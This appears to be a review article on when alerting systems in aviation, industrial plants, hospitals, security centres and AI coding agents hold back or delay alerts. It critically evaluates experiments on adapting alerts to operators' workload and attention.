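According to an airline take-off policy quoted in the forum post *company policy during take off*, the aircraft inhibits many warnings and cautions between 80 knots and 1,500 feet to reduce the risk of a bad decision to stop. Pilots should therefore treat any alert that does appear as significant. Suppose 100 faults occur at high speed and five of them justify stopping. If the computer shows all 100, an alert has a 5 percent chance of justifying a stop. If it holds back 90 of the 95 that don't justify stopping, the chance is 50 percent.

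Alerts about failures that justify stopping a takeoff have to get through. *Takeoff Safety*, a presentation from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, lists only engine failure, fire, and an aircraft that is unsafe or unable to fly as reasons to stop at high speed. Even warnings, the most urgent category of cockpit alert, can be held back briefly. The Boeing 737 has a system that detects windshear, a sudden change in wind, ahead of the aircraft. According to its manual, as quoted in *inhibits on takeoff roll Boeing 737 NG*, the aircraft inhibits new windshear cautions between 80 knots and 400 feet, and new windshear warnings between 100 knots and 50 feet. The pilot who posted the extract supposes that the aim is to prevent needless high-speed stops.

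### A new alert with a cut-off at 80 knots

A recent change to the Airbus A330 shows how a manufacturer chooses when to start holding an alert. In 2018, an A330 took off from Brisbane without a valid airspeed reading. Red flags replaced the airspeed on both pilots' displays early in the take-off, but the crew did not see or respond to them until the aircraft was too fast to stop safely. They continued the take-off and returned to the airport. Australia's transport safety investigator, ATSB (2025), concluded that surprise, uncertainty, time pressure and poor communication between the pilots had probably led to stress and high workload. ATSB (2022) identified the lack of an audible alert with the flags as a safety issue because other critical failures on the aircraft had both a visual and an audible alert.

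In April 2025, Airbus published a modification for one version of the A330, with others to follow. Modified aircraft stop using an airspeed source if its reading differs from the speed over the ground by more than 30 knots. If several sources are wrong while the aircraft is below 80 knots, the pilots immediately get a light, a chime and amber messages. Above 80 knots, the aircraft holds the alert until it has climbed to 1,500 feet. If the aircraft lifts off 20 seconds after reaching 80 knots and then climbs at 2,000 feet a minute, an alert triggered at 80 knots is delayed by about 65 seconds.

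The aircraft's response to the fault doesn't depend on when it alerts the pilots. As soon as it detects several wrong airspeeds, it switches to a different set of flight-control rules, even if the alert about the switch is on hold.

Whether pilots get the alert in time depends on how badly the sensor is blocked. With no wind, a sensor that reads zero is 30 knots out when the aircraft reaches 30 knots, well before the cut-off. A sensor that reads 70 percent of the true speed is not 30 knots out until the aircraft reaches 100 knots, so the alert would not sound until after take-off. Airbus' *Unreliable airspeed at takeoff* describes an intermediate case where the captain's display showed 41 knots when the co-pilot's showed about 80. The new alert would probably have sounded in that case, but only just before the cut-off.

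Pilots have another chance to notice an airspeed discrepancy at 100 knots, when one of them calls out the speed and the other compares it with their own display. Airbus calls this check the last line of defence. Between January 2020 and March 2021, Airbus received 55 reports of unreliable airspeed at take-off, and in 36 of them the crew noticed the discrepancy and stopped. Holding back the alert above 80 knots is easier to justify because this check remains, but the pilots then have to catch the discrepancy without the alert's help.

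### What aviation regulators require

The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010) sets out one accepted way for manufacturers to meet the US rules on cockpit alerts, and the FAA lists it as active. The European text is almost identical. The rule published with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *CS 25.1321 Arrangement and visibility* defines three categories of alert. A warning needs immediate awareness and response. A caution needs immediate awareness and a later response. An advisory needs awareness and may need a later response. Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing.

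The FAA recommends inhibiting an alert in three situations:

- The crew could create a hazard by responding to the alert or being distracted by it.
- The alert would tell them something they don't need to know.
- Several alerts follow from one fault, and a single higher-level alert can replace them.

Manufacturers should document analyses and tests showing that delaying or inhibiting alerts doesn't reduce safety. The evaluation should cover the inhibition logic in normal and emergency conditions and include pilots with varied experience.

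The guidance allows an alert's priority to depend on context, but its examples of context are the state of the aircraft, the phase of flight and the configuration of the aircraft's systems. The manufacturer assesses how the alerts affect pilot workload during evaluation. In effect, the designer estimates workload once, for a typical crew in each phase, and the aircraft applies that estimate to every later flight.

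Crews can inhibit some alerts themselves, for instance when they plan to land with an unusual flap setting that would set off a configuration alert. The FAA asks for a clear indication for as long as the alert is inhibited. If the crew clears a message while the fault continues, they should be able to call it back. Both regulators also require a way to silence a faulty alert, but the control must not be where a pilot could press it out of habit.

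According to *Inhibiting FLTA Alerts*, from a manual by the avionics company Garmin, the display shows "TER/OBST INHIB" when the crew turns off alerts about terrain ahead. Some protection remains, because a separate low-altitude message can still appear if the aircraft is on a satellite-guided approach and at least 164 feet too low at the start of the final segment.

### Industrial and nuclear plants

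In older control rooms, each alarm needed its own wiring and panel space, so engineers had to choose which ones to install. Digital control systems made alarms almost free to add, and installers often set them by habit at 20 and 80 percent of a measurement's range. A plant with 1,000 measurements could end up with 2,000 alarms without anyone deciding that an operator needed them.

The industry responded by setting targets for the number of alarms. The main documents are the British guideline EEMUA 191, the American standard ISA-18.2, and its international counterpart, IEC 62682. In all three, an average of about one alarm every ten minutes is acceptable for one operator. The most an operator can manage, according to ISA-18.2, is about two every ten minutes. More than ten in ten minutes counts as an alarm flood.

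One alarm every ten minutes is 144 a day. The usual advice is to give about 80 percent of alarms low priority, 15 percent medium and 5 percent high, which would leave about seven high-priority alarms a day. But a plant with that daily average could still have 100 of its 144 alarms during one ten-minute upset, so the standards also include a measure of how much time a plant spends in alarm flood.

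These rates assume that the operator's capacity is fixed, as does the cap on alerts in Drone Response. But Drone Response applies its cap as each alert arrives, while plants mainly use their targets to judge the alarm system afterwards. If an operator receives 40 alarms in ten minutes, engineers are supposed to find out why and remove or redesign the alarms that contributed most. The control system doesn't hold back 30 of them to meet the target.

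Two other methods do hold back alarms as they arise. One is shelving, in which the operator temporarily silences an alarm. Suppose a faulty level sensor sets off an alarm every 20 seconds. The operator can shelve the alarm for two hours while a technician replaces the sensor, and the alarm returns automatically when the time is up. Meanwhile, it stays on a list of shelved alarms that the operator can open. The company that runs the plant decides who may shelve which alarms and for how long.

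Control systems that suppress alarms by plant state hold back those expected in the plant's current condition. For example, they hold back a pump's low-flow alarm while the pump is off for maintenance. One failure can also set off dozens of downstream alarms, and the system can show the first and hold back the rest. Like flight phase, plant state indicates both whether an alarm is useful and how busy the operator is likely to be.

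When a nuclear reactor shuts down automatically, many readings leave their normal range at once, as they should, and operators have to find the few that are unexpected. US nuclear guidance distinguishes suppression, which hides an alarm but lets operators call it up, from filtering, which makes the alarm unavailable to them. The distinction matters when the system wrongly holds back an alarm, because operators can discover the mistake only if they can still call the alarm up.

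### Hospitals

Patient monitors can delay an alarm for a few seconds in case the problem goes away. If a patient moves a hand and the oxygen reading dips for eight seconds, a monitor with a 15-second delay stays silent. If the oxygen level has really fallen, the nurse hears the alarm 15 seconds late. The delay depends only on how long the reading stays abnormal, so it is the same whether the nurse is free or resuscitating another patient.

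The international standard for alarms on medical equipment, IEC 60601-1-8, bases an alarm's priority on how serious the harm could be and how soon it could begin. It also requires equipment to show when someone has paused an alarm or switched it off.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence-based practices for prevention and management of medical device alarm fatigue*, describe a programme that combined delays with other changes. It ran in the first half of 2024 in a recovery room in Henan, China, that receives more than 60,000 patients a year after anaesthesia. The team condensed published guidance into 26 recommendations and turned these into 30 checkable items.

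Nurses were to set alarm limits 20 to 30 percent above and below the patient's own average. For an average heart rate of 80, the alarm would sound below 64 or above 96 at 20 percent, and below 56 or above 104 at 30 percent. Heart-rhythm alarms could wait at most 10 seconds before sounding, and other alarms 15 to 30 seconds. The department sorted alarms into three priorities, each with its own response time. Under the guidance it used, cardiac arrest and the most dangerous heart rhythms have the highest priority. Some alarms were to start quietly and get louder if the problem continued.

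Staff reported less alarm fatigue after the programme, and problems linked to alarm handling became less frequent. These results are weak evidence for delays in particular, because the programme also included staff training, a change in how nurses attached electrodes, and weekly discussions of articles about alarm fatigue. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these effects. The weekly discussions may also have influenced how staff reported their own fatigue.

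Medication alerts interrupt doctors while they are placing orders. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma, 2026) reports that doctors consistently override more than 90 percent of drug interaction alerts. Many hospitals respond by sorting these alerts into tiers. Typically, the software blocks the most dangerous combinations, requires a reason before allowing less dangerous ones, and shows minor interactions as text that needs no response.

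The software can also tailor alerts to the patient. An alert about a drug that the kidneys clear is more useful when the patient's kidneys are failing than when they are healthy. Alruwaili and colleagues cite a study in several US hospitals in which tailoring kidney-related alerts was associated with fewer inappropriate overrides. Tiers and tailoring both depend only on the drug and the patient, so a doctor placing the first order of the day gets the same alerts as one placing the fiftieth for the same drug and patient.

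### Security centres

Many security centres use risk-based alerting, which scores alerts by how likely they are to be part of an attack. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and a large outgoing transfer might each be too minor to investigate. If all three occur on one computer within a day, they could mean that an intruder is stealing data. The software stores every alert in a central index, adds up the scores for each computer or user, and notifies an analyst only when the total passes a threshold.

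Centres that have adopted the method report large improvements. One, cited by Uetz and colleagues, raised the share of alerts that were real from 7 to 33 percent. To test the method systematically, Uetz and colleagues replaced the threshold with a ranking, in which analysts start with the riskiest alert and work down until they run out of time. An analyst who has eight hours and spends 15 minutes on each alert will review only the top 32, however tired they are.

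The researchers scored alerts on five features: the severity the detection rule assigned, how many alerts occurred close together on the same machine, how many different kinds there were, how rare the alert was, and how irregularly it occurred. They used AUROC (the AUC used earlier for body sensors) to measure how well the rankings separated real alerts from false ones.

| Ranking method | Average AUROC over eight datasets |
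|---|---|
| Random order | 0.50 |
| Rarity, over one day | 0.48 |
| Severity alone | 0.72 |
| Variety of alerts, over one hour | 0.87 |
| All five features combined | 0.92 |
| All five features, using only earlier alerts | 0.75 |

The combined method did much better than severity alone, even though the researchers chose its weights for each dataset using the other seven. But the last row shows that much of this advantage depends on waiting. The best version scores an alert using what happened both before and after it, because an attack's first step looks more suspicious once the second has occurred. A live system that scored each alert on arrival would rank alerts only slightly better than severity does. To get the full benefit, it would have to hold alerts for a while or keep revising their scores.

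The datasets are also unlike most real networks. Seven of the eight came from test environments, and in one, 98 percent of the alerts were real. The eighth is the week of company alerts described earlier, which included a simulated attack.

Uetz and colleagues assume that every alert takes the same time to review, which they acknowledge may be too simple. Ndichu and colleagues likewise recommend judging a ranking by its top *k* alerts, where *k* is the number that analysts handle in a day. Yet their definition of alert fatigue includes the fall in an analyst's accuracy over a shift. If accuracy falls, a better system might put the hardest cases early in the shift or shorten the list towards the end. Only a small share of the 87 core studies in their survey had evidence from production or field settings, so even the simpler assumption of a fixed capacity has had little testing with working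 analysts.

### AI agents that ask for permission

AI coding agents can also interrupt their supervisors to ask permission before steps such as editing a file or running a command. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can reduce these requests by permanently allowing certain commands or choosing a mode in which the agent edits files without asking. They can also confine the agent to a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, so that it asks only when it needs to reach something outside.

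These rules depend on the action and its possible consequences, not on how many requests are waiting for the user or whether the user approved the last fifty without reading them.

Holding back a permission request is also different from holding back a battery notice. Drone 3 keeps flying while its notice waits, but an agent that needs permission must either stop work or go ahead without it. Delaying requests until the user is free would slow the agent down, and dropping them would mean granting permission on the user's behalf.

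### Who sets the rules, and what the operator can see

| Field | Who sets the rules | What the rules depend on | What has to get through | What the operator can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Manufacturer, with the regulator's approval | Phase of flight | Failures that justify stopping at high speed | That inhibition is on; some held alerts appear later |
| Industrial plants | Operating company, guided by standards | Plant state, or the operator's own choice | Alarms that the company excludes from shelving | A list of shelved alarms |
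| Patient monitors | Hospital department and nurses | Duration and priority of the alarm | Dangerous heart rhythms, after a short delay at most | Whether an alarm is paused or off |
| Medication alerts | Hospital and software supplier | Drug and patient | The most dangerous combinations | Minor alerts, as text that doesn't interrupt |
| Security centres | The centre itself | Estimated risk and a fixed capacity | Nothing by general rule | Unread alerts, if the analyst searches for them |
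| AI coding agents | User, within the developer's limits | Type of action | Requests for steps outside the permitted limits | Completed steps, in the session's record |

Aviation is the most strictly regulated of these fields. A manufacturer has to satisfy a regulator before the first passenger flight, whereas a security centre can change its alert threshold in an afternoon. Security is also the only one of these fields with no general rule to protect the most serious alerts. If a real attack gets a low score, its alert stays at the bottom of the list with the false ones.

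Systems in these fields also differ in how much they show about held alerts. Pilots who see "T.O. INHIBIT" know that the aircraft may be holding alerts, but not whether it is holding any. A list of shelved alarms shows each one. The list seems better for the river search, because the operator could glance at it after rejecting a sighting and see that drone 3's battery notice was waiting. During take-off, however, such a list could show pilots the information that the inhibition is meant to keep from them until they are safely in the air.

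Shelving and manual inhibition come closest to using the operator's state, because operators can silence an alert when they judge themselves too busy for it. They know things about their own workload that no sensor described earlier can measure reliably. But they have to make that judgment for each alert, which is hardest when they have the least attention to spare.

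## Does adapting alerts to the operator improve performance?

An alerting system can adapt to its operator by adding an alert when she seems unaware of something, for example by saying "battery" if she hasn't looked at drone 3 since its charge fell. It can also remove or postpone an alert when she seems busy or already informed, as when it holds the battery notice during the sighting. Evidence that adding alerts helps doesn't show that removing them does, because the two can fail in very different ways.

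An unnecessary alert gives the operator information she didn't need, but if the system wrongly removes an alert, she may never learn of the problem, and she won't report a higher workload because of it. An experiment on removing alerts therefore has to count the events that people miss. It should also compare the adaptive system with a fixed filter, since a rule such as "hide all minor notices" can lower workload without any estimate of the operator's state. The participants should be people who do the job, because they have already learned which alerts they can ignore.

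### Adding alerts for pilots who haven't looked

Schwerd and Schulte directly tested the effect of adding alerts in a cockpit experiment. When a pilot's awareness deviation for an instrument stayed high, a computer voice named that instrument. Five of the ten participants were professional pilots, and flying experience ranged from 500 to 29,000 hours. After about an hour of training, each pilot flew for half an hour without alerts and then half an hour with them.

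The pilots had to hold a target altitude and speed while following a route. Simulated gusts pushed the aircraft off its altitude or speed about 3.5 times a minute, and because visibility was poor, pilots could notice this only from their instruments. Each trial also included two system warnings and five or six messages with new targets.

Average speed error fell significantly in the trial with alerts. Altitude error also fell and route error rose, but both changes could be due to chance. The next table shows how long pilots took to look at the relevant display after something changed.

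| What changed | Without alerts: mean (standard deviation) | With alerts: mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0.93 s (1.04) | 0.83 s (0.75) |
| Speed | 1.25 s (1.56) | 1.09 s (1.19) |
| Route | 1.01 s (1.84) | 1.70 s (2.74) |
| New warning | 3.96 s (11.86) | 1.23 s (0.94) |
| New message | 7.93 s (22.49) | 3.18 s (3.45) |

For altitude and speed, the mean times hardly changed, but the times varied significantly less. The design should produce this result, because pilots usually looked before the two-second delay ran out and an alert could therefore shorten only the unusually long lapses.

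The alerts can hardly have caused the fall from 3.96 to 1.23 seconds for warnings. The voice spoke only after a warning had gone unseen for five seconds. In the trial with alerts, the 20 warnings had a mean of 1.23 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.94, so at most one can have taken longer than five seconds. The figures for the trial without alerts are close to what would result if 19 warnings took 1.2 seconds each and one took 55. The whole difference may therefore come from a single lapse in the first trial. An alert would probably have shortened that lapse, but nothing similar happened in the second trial for it to shorten.

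The result for messages is better evidence because there were lapses for the voice to interrupt. The times for messages in the second trial varied enough that some messages must have gone unseen for more than five seconds.

Schwerd and Schulte acknowledge that practice could also explain the improvements, because every pilot flew without alerts first. Having half the pilots start with alerts would have helped separate the effect of practice from that of the alerts. The fixed order also makes the rise in route error harder to dismiss, since practice should have reduced that error too.

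The researchers suggest that the altitude and speed alerts distracted pilots from the route, or that pilots stopped heeding the route alert because it sometimes sounded when they were on course. The system didn't check whether the pilot was making an error before giving a spoken alert. Some pilots said they lost trust after a few false alerts. Most still found the alerts helpful and thought they came about often enough, but gave low ratings for their trust in the system and their understanding of it. Nobody had explained its logic to them. Schwerd and Schulte also observed that the alerts increased stress in pilots already under high workload.

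The comparison favored the alerts because they were tested against no support at all. The simulator already had the target and actual speeds, so it could have announced "speed" whenever the difference passed a limit, without eye tracking. Such an alarm would also have stayed silent when the pilot was on course. Pilots with high awareness deviation also tended to make the largest errors, so the simpler alarm would probably have sounded most often for them.

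Unlike that alarm, the eye tracker could be used to hold back a spoken alert when the pilot doesn't need it because they have seen the error and are correcting it. The experiment didn't test whether this advantage is worth the extra false alerts.

### Earlier systems that direct attention

Schwerd and Schulte summarise four earlier systems, three of which had better results than the fourth. The first, by Bosse and colleagues (2009), helped people identify threatening ships and aircraft on a naval display. It estimated where the person was paying attention, compared this with where attention was needed, and made neglected ships and aircraft more conspicuous. People performed significantly better with the system than without it.

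A later version of the software appears in a thesis by van Maanen (2010), *Adaptive Support for Human-Computer Teams*. At each time step, the software updates its estimate for each part of the screen:

attention now = λ × previous attention + (1 − λ) × new share of attention

The new share is larger for conspicuous objects and smaller for objects far from where the person is looking. The constant λ sets how long earlier attention counts. In the published code, earlier attention keeps 80 percent of its weight each second, so its influence halves in about three seconds. A contact can therefore start to count as neglected soon after the person looks away, even if it has not changed. Awareness deviation, by contrast, would stay at zero until the contact's value changed.

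*Development and Evaluation of an Assistant System to Aid Monitoring Behavior* (Fortmann and Mengeringhausen, 2014) describes a system for operators supervising drones. The system added visual cues to the display to guide the operator's eyes towards information that needed attention. According to Schwerd and Schulte, operators detected drone malfunctions and intruders faster. Fortmann and Mengeringhausen report two studies, with positive effects on many but not all of their measures, which included awareness, workload and user acceptance.

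Schwarz and Fuchs (2017) combined body signals, behaviour and performance to detect problems with either workload or attention, and their system could respond in five ways. Adapting to awareness had an advantage over adapting to workload and performance because it prevented drops in performance by guiding people to the most relevant parts of the task. This makes sense for a system that has to decide what to show, since a workload score measures how busy the operator is but doesn't identify which drone she has overlooked.

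The fourth system, which Lounis and colleagues (2020) built for cockpits, did not improve how well pilots flew. It compared how long a pilot looked at each instrument with a database of standard gaze behaviour, and gave a spoken alert when the pilot's monitoring seemed poor. Pilots did turn their attention to critical instruments, but false alarms lowered their ratings of the system. A pilot may have a good reason to depart from the standard pattern, and looking at an instrument helps only if its reading calls for a different action. Lounis and colleagues concluded that the system should also use flight data, though Schwerd and Schulte's system used such data and still gave false alerts.

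### Cueing only what the operator has missed

Another experiment in van Maanen's thesis comes closer to testing whether an estimate of attention is useful. It compared three kinds of support for the naval task:

- "Fixed" support worked out a decision and suggested it, whatever the person was doing.
- "Liberal" support directed the person to information that the task required, adapting only to the contacts they had already selected as threatening.
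- "Conservative" support did the same, but only if the software estimated that the person wasn't already paying attention to that information.

Switching from liberal to conservative support removes cues about things the person already seems to be attending to. This is much like holding back a battery notice because the operator has just read drone 3's panel.

The overall results did not confirm the researchers' expectation that conservative support would produce the best performance. More competent participants trusted the system more when it adapted to their needs. Lucassen (2009), in *Adaptive support of human attention allocation using cognitive models*, appears to describe the same experiment. Adaptive support did not significantly improve performance, but it removed the harmful effects of inappropriate reliance seen with fixed support.

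That benefit may have little to do with estimating attention. Fixed support gives people a decision they can accept without checking, whereas both adaptive versions leave them to examine the information and decide. A system could direct people to information without tracking their eyes.

Conservative support may not improve performance, because it can withhold cues the operator needs. Suppose 100 contacts need attention, the operator has overlooked 20 of them, and the software is right 80 percent of the time about whether she has attended to a contact. Liberal support cues all 100. Conservative support cues 32, made up of 16 of the 20 she has overlooked and 16 of the 80 she has attended to. She gets 68 fewer cues, but four overlooked contacts have no cue. Performance improves only if the time and attention she saves outweigh the loss of those four cues. The naval experiment found no clear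 improvement, perhaps because the gains and losses roughly cancelled out or because the experiment was too small to detect a difference.

### Alerts that arrive when pilots are busiest

In *Fighter Cockpit Adaption to Online Situation Awareness Measurement*, Schwerd and Schulte tested their approach with working military pilots. They first interviewed eight German fighter pilots about the information each decision in a mission requires. They then built twelve kinds of assistance into a simulator, using spoken messages and map markings, and asked three fighter pilots to try them. This time, they explained the system to the pilots beforehand.

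The pilots rated the assistance positively, especially the markings on the map. But they ignored it as soon as their workload was high, and in some trials they could not remember receiving a particular kind of alert. They also disliked alerts that only told them what they should already know, and wanted alerts only when they had to act.

The system's design makes the workload problem worse. A pilot who concentrates on one demanding task looks less at everything else, so awareness deviation grows for the neglected items and the system sends more alerts. In the river search, an operator studying drone 2's video could start getting alerts about the other three drones because she is busy. Schwerd and Schulte suggest delaying these alerts until the pilot finishes the task, or interrupting more forcefully if the matter is critical.

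In a few situations, pilots had the opposite problem and stopped monitoring a display because they relied on the spoken messages to tell them what mattered. If designers later make the system hold back some messages under high load, these pilots may take silence to mean that nothing has changed.

The ratings and interviews revealed these problems, but three pilots are too few to show how common they are. The researchers also didn't compare flying with and without the assistance. The results are a good reason to consider load when deciding whether to alert, but they aren't evidence that the pilots would have performed better with fewer alerts.

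### Moving minor messages out of view

*Non-urgent Messages Do Not Jump into My Headset Suddenly!* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a way of making less important messages less conspicuous. Eighteen people wore a virtual-reality headset that simulated mixed reality, in which digital objects appear over the real world. They collected balls in a maze, counted up in twos and answered questions about a text. Each task lasted about five minutes, with a message every 20 to 30 seconds.

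In the standard version, every message appeared at the top of the central view. In the adaptive version, non-urgent messages became icons that people could see only by turning their heads slightly. Moderately urgent messages followed the person's hand. Very urgent ones moved from the left edge to the centre over two seconds.

Participants reported lower overall workload on NASA-TLX with the adaptive version, including lower mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Thirteen of the 18 preferred it. Participants' ratings of how easily they noticed messages and whether they felt they were missing urgent ones did not differ significantly between versions.

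Here "adaptive" means that the software adapted to each message's urgency, which two researchers had labelled in advance. It placed messages by that label whether the person was idle or struggling. The result supports sorting messages by urgency, which a fixed rule can do, but it provides little evidence on whether estimating load would improve performance further.

The study also doesn't report how many urgent messages people missed. If someone didn't deal with a very urgent message within 15 seconds, Zheng and colleagues assumed the person had judged it less urgent and counted it as wrongly labelled, but the person may not have noticed it. The researchers identified an urgent message wrongly labelled as non-urgent only if the person opened its icon and responded within 30 seconds. One that stayed unopened would have looked like a correctly labelled minor message. Participants had sorted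 reworded versions of the messages by urgency beforehand, so the researchers could have used those answers to look for misses.

Zheng and colleagues also estimated how many labelling errors people would tolerate. They added together the percentage of non-urgent messages that the system made too prominent and the percentage of urgent messages that it made too inconspicuous. According to their published equation, a person is equally likely to prefer either version when this total is about 56 percentage points, for instance 28 from each type of error. The predicted chance of preferring the adaptive version is 89 percent at a total of 40 and 14 percent at a total of 70.

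This threshold is a poor guide for the river search. It is based on only five people who preferred the standard version, and it gives a needless interruption the same weight as a hidden urgent message. Two of those five rejected the adaptive version because they would not accept the risk of missing something urgent. Most participants also had little experience of virtual reality, and none was doing a job in which a missed message could lead to an injury.

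### Fewer alarms for nurses

In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (2018), Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues had ten nurses and 20 nursing assistants work in a simulated ward with three mannequins as patients. One mannequin was connected to a monitor that raised alarms while participants did other work, such as calling the pharmacy, entering blood results and giving pain medicine.

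Half the participants got the monitor's default settings, which produced 18 alarms. The other half got settings adjusted to the patient's condition, which produced 11. None of the seven removed alarms needed action.

| | Default settings | Adjusted settings |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms presented | 18 | 11 |
| Alarms that needed action | 8 | 8 |
| Average workload score | 57.6 | 52.4 |
| Share of alarms addressed | 68.9% | 86.7% |
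| Share of addressed alarms handled incorrectly | 9.5% | 2.6% |

These results favour the adjusted settings, but the higher response rate doesn't show that staff missed fewer important alarms. Staff addressed an average of about 12.4 alarms with default settings and 9.5 with adjusted settings. The default group could have dealt with all eight alarms that needed action and ignored some of the others, while the adjusted group could have missed one or two of the eight. Shanmugham and colleagues don't report responses to those eight alarms separately, so we can't tell which setting led staff to miss fewer of them.

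The fall in errors is more convincing. The average participant handled about 1.2 alarms incorrectly with default settings and 0.2 with adjusted ones, a much larger reduction than in the number of alarms they addressed. But the removed alarms may have been the ones staff most often got wrong, so the error rate could have fallen even if nobody handled the remaining alarms any better.

The adjusted settings were also a fixed filter based on the patient, so the monitor would have raised the same 11 alarms for a nurse with nothing else to do. If removing seven useless alarms already lowers workload and errors, a system that also estimates the nurse's load has to improve on that result, not just on the default settings.

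### Nurse workload in an elderly-care system

The software in Nahid, Ahad and Inoue (2025), *Context-Aware Alerting in Elderly Care Facilities*, does use staff workload. It watches residents through cameras and predicts when someone is about to stand up and may fall. It then discards some alerts, delays others, and uses the language model GPT-4 to judge the priority of the rest and choose which nurse to alert. The delay depends on

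0.5 × (1 − urgency) + 0.25 × workload + 0.25 × care term

Workload is the share of nurses on duty who are busy, and the care term reflects the resident's condition. Going from no nurses busy to all nurses busy adds 0.25, the same as lowering urgency from 1 to 0.5. The researchers chose these weights by hand. Because the formula uses the team's average workload, an alert for an idle nurse is delayed longer when her colleagues are busy.

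Nahid and colleagues tested the software on a week of recorded lunchtimes at a Japanese care home with 28 residents and four nurses. They compared its choices with the moments when staff in the recordings called a nurse. The full system was 98 percent accurate, versus 78 percent for a version that used rules without the language model. It also cut alerts per nurse by 72.5 percent compared with alerting everyone.

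Most of that reduction comes from sending each alert to one nurse instead of all four. Even picking that nurse at random would cut the average number of alerts per nurse by 75 percent. The published miss rates are also misleading. They include a 79 percent miss rate for the method that alerts every nurse, even though it would always alert the right one. That method seems to have been scored as if it picked one nurse at random.

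The comparison with simpler rules is more useful, but it doesn't isolate the effect of workload. The rule-based versions also delayed alerts, and the researchers didn't test a version without workload in the formula. The gain from 78 to 98 percent therefore supports using the language model's judgments, but it doesn't show that delaying alerts when nurses are busy helps.

The test used recordings, so no nurse received the software's alerts. High accuracy means that the software's decisions matched what staff had done, including any mistakes. Accuracy can't show whether nurses would have felt less burdened, reached residents sooner or prevented more falls.

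### Testing whether load should hold back alerts

The next table applies the three requirements for a convincing test to the main studies.

| Study | What the system changed | Did it count missed events? | Did it compare with a simple fixed filter? | Did working professionals use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwerd and Schulte, first simulator study | Added alerts when awareness seemed low | No, it measured time to look | No, only with no alerts | Five of ten pilots |
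| Schwerd and Schulte, fighter study | Added alerts when awareness seemed low | No | No | Yes, three pilots |
| Zheng and colleagues | Moved messages according to urgency | No, it used ratings | No, only with all messages in central view | No |
| Shanmugham and colleagues | Removed alarms according to the patient's condition | Not separately for alarms that needed action | The system was itself a fixed filter | Yes, nurses and assistants |
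| Nahid and colleagues | Discarded, delayed and redirected alerts, partly by team workload | Yes, on recordings | Yes, but the rules also delayed alerts | No, nobody received the alerts |

None of these studies held back alerts from people at work based on their measured load and then counted what those people missed. The pupil-based system for simulated air traffic control described earlier comes closer, because it postponed interruptions when load seemed high. But postponing an interruption mainly tests timing, and doesn't show whether an operator is better off without an alert that could have helped her notice a fault.

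A more direct test could use the river search in a simulator. Experienced drone operators would fly several missions with three versions of the system, in random order. One would show every notice immediately, one would hold all non-critical notices whenever a sighting was open, and one would hold them only when estimated load was high. Researchers would plant faults and record how many the operators missed, how long they took to find the rest, and how well they judged the sightings.

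The load-based filter and the fixed-rule filter should hold back about the same number of notices. Otherwise, one could lower workload and cause more misses just by holding back more. With equal numbers, any difference would depend on whether the load estimate gave better timing than the fixed rule.

Such a test would need many more events than the cockpit experiment had. Suppose operators miss 10 percent of planted faults with the fixed filter and 5 percent with the adaptive one. Researchers would need about 430 faults per filter to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, even if every fault counted as an independent observation. With 20 faults per filter, as with the warnings in the cockpit experiment, they would expect two misses with the fixed filter and one with the adaptive filter.

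## How can holding back alerts cause harm, and what limits the harm?

When the system wrongly holds back an alert, the error stays hidden unless designers look for it. For example, if the system holds back drone 3's battery notice and the drone then comes down in the river, the operator may blame the battery because she never knew about the notice.

### Losing an alert the operator needed

Wrongful suppression means holding back an alert that the operator needed. The system may overestimate her awareness, for instance because her eyes rested on drone 3's panel while she was thinking about the sighting. It may also underestimate how critical the alert is, by treating a failing battery cell as normal drain.

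Even a small error rate causes missed events when there are many alerts. Suppose each mission produces five non-critical notices that the operator needs, and the system wrongly holds back 2 percent of such notices. If the errors are independent, about one mission in ten loses at least one notice, and a team that flies 200 missions a year loses about 20 notices. Conklin and colleagues cite a survey in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and reported that 83 percent were false. That leaves about 760 true alerts a day, so wrongly holding back 1 percent of them would hide seven or eight a day, or roughly 2,800 a year.

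An error rate measures the harm only if the designer states it as the share of needed alerts that the system held back. Suppose 1,000 alerts arrive, the operator needs 50 of them, and the system holds back 900, including 5 that she needed. She lost 10 percent of the alerts she needed, yet a supplier could truthfully advertise that the system was right about 99.4 percent of the alerts it held back.

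One safeguard is to keep re-checking held alerts. At 30 percent charge, drone 3 normally has ten minutes before it must turn back. If a cell fails and the drain rises from two points a minute to five, the five-minute flight home uses 25 points, so the drone must turn back within one minute. If the system re-checks the alert only when the sighting closes 40 seconds later, the operator has 20 seconds to act. Checking every few seconds lets the system send the alert almost as soon as the drain changes.

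Schwerd and Schulte ran their awareness calculation in a continuous loop of this kind, but they used it to add alerts, so their experiment doesn't show how many wrongful suppressions re-checking would prevent. Re-checking also can't correct every error. If the system has wrongly recorded that the operator read the panel, checking that record again gives the same answer. A time limit on every held alert covers that case, because the alert eventually goes out regardless of the record.

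The system can also send an alert when it is unsure whether to hold it. Suppose missing a needed notice does 60 units of harm and an interruption does 3. Holding the notice is then worthwhile only if the chance that the operator needs it is below 5 percent. If the estimate is 3 percent but the evidence is so thin that the true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 10 percent, a cautious system uses 10 percent and sends the notice. Strictly minimizing expected harm would mean using the average instead, so the cautious approach gives her some extra alerts. That seems justified, since load estimates in particular were much less accurate on new people and new tasks.

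*Veritas-RPM* (2026) takes the opposite approach with software that filters alerts from patients monitored at home. The software makes a final decision on every case so that staff never have to handle one it couldn't resolve. In simulated cases, it correctly handled 83.7 percent of false alerts. Its mistaken escalations occurred when several of its component programs claimed the same alert and it lacked the information to settle the conflict. These mistakes were relatively safe because they would have sent staff an alert they didn't need, but forcing a decision doesn't guarantee that other mistakes will be as safe. The 83.7 percent figure also doesn't measure how many genuine alerts the software would silence.

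### When danger and load rise together

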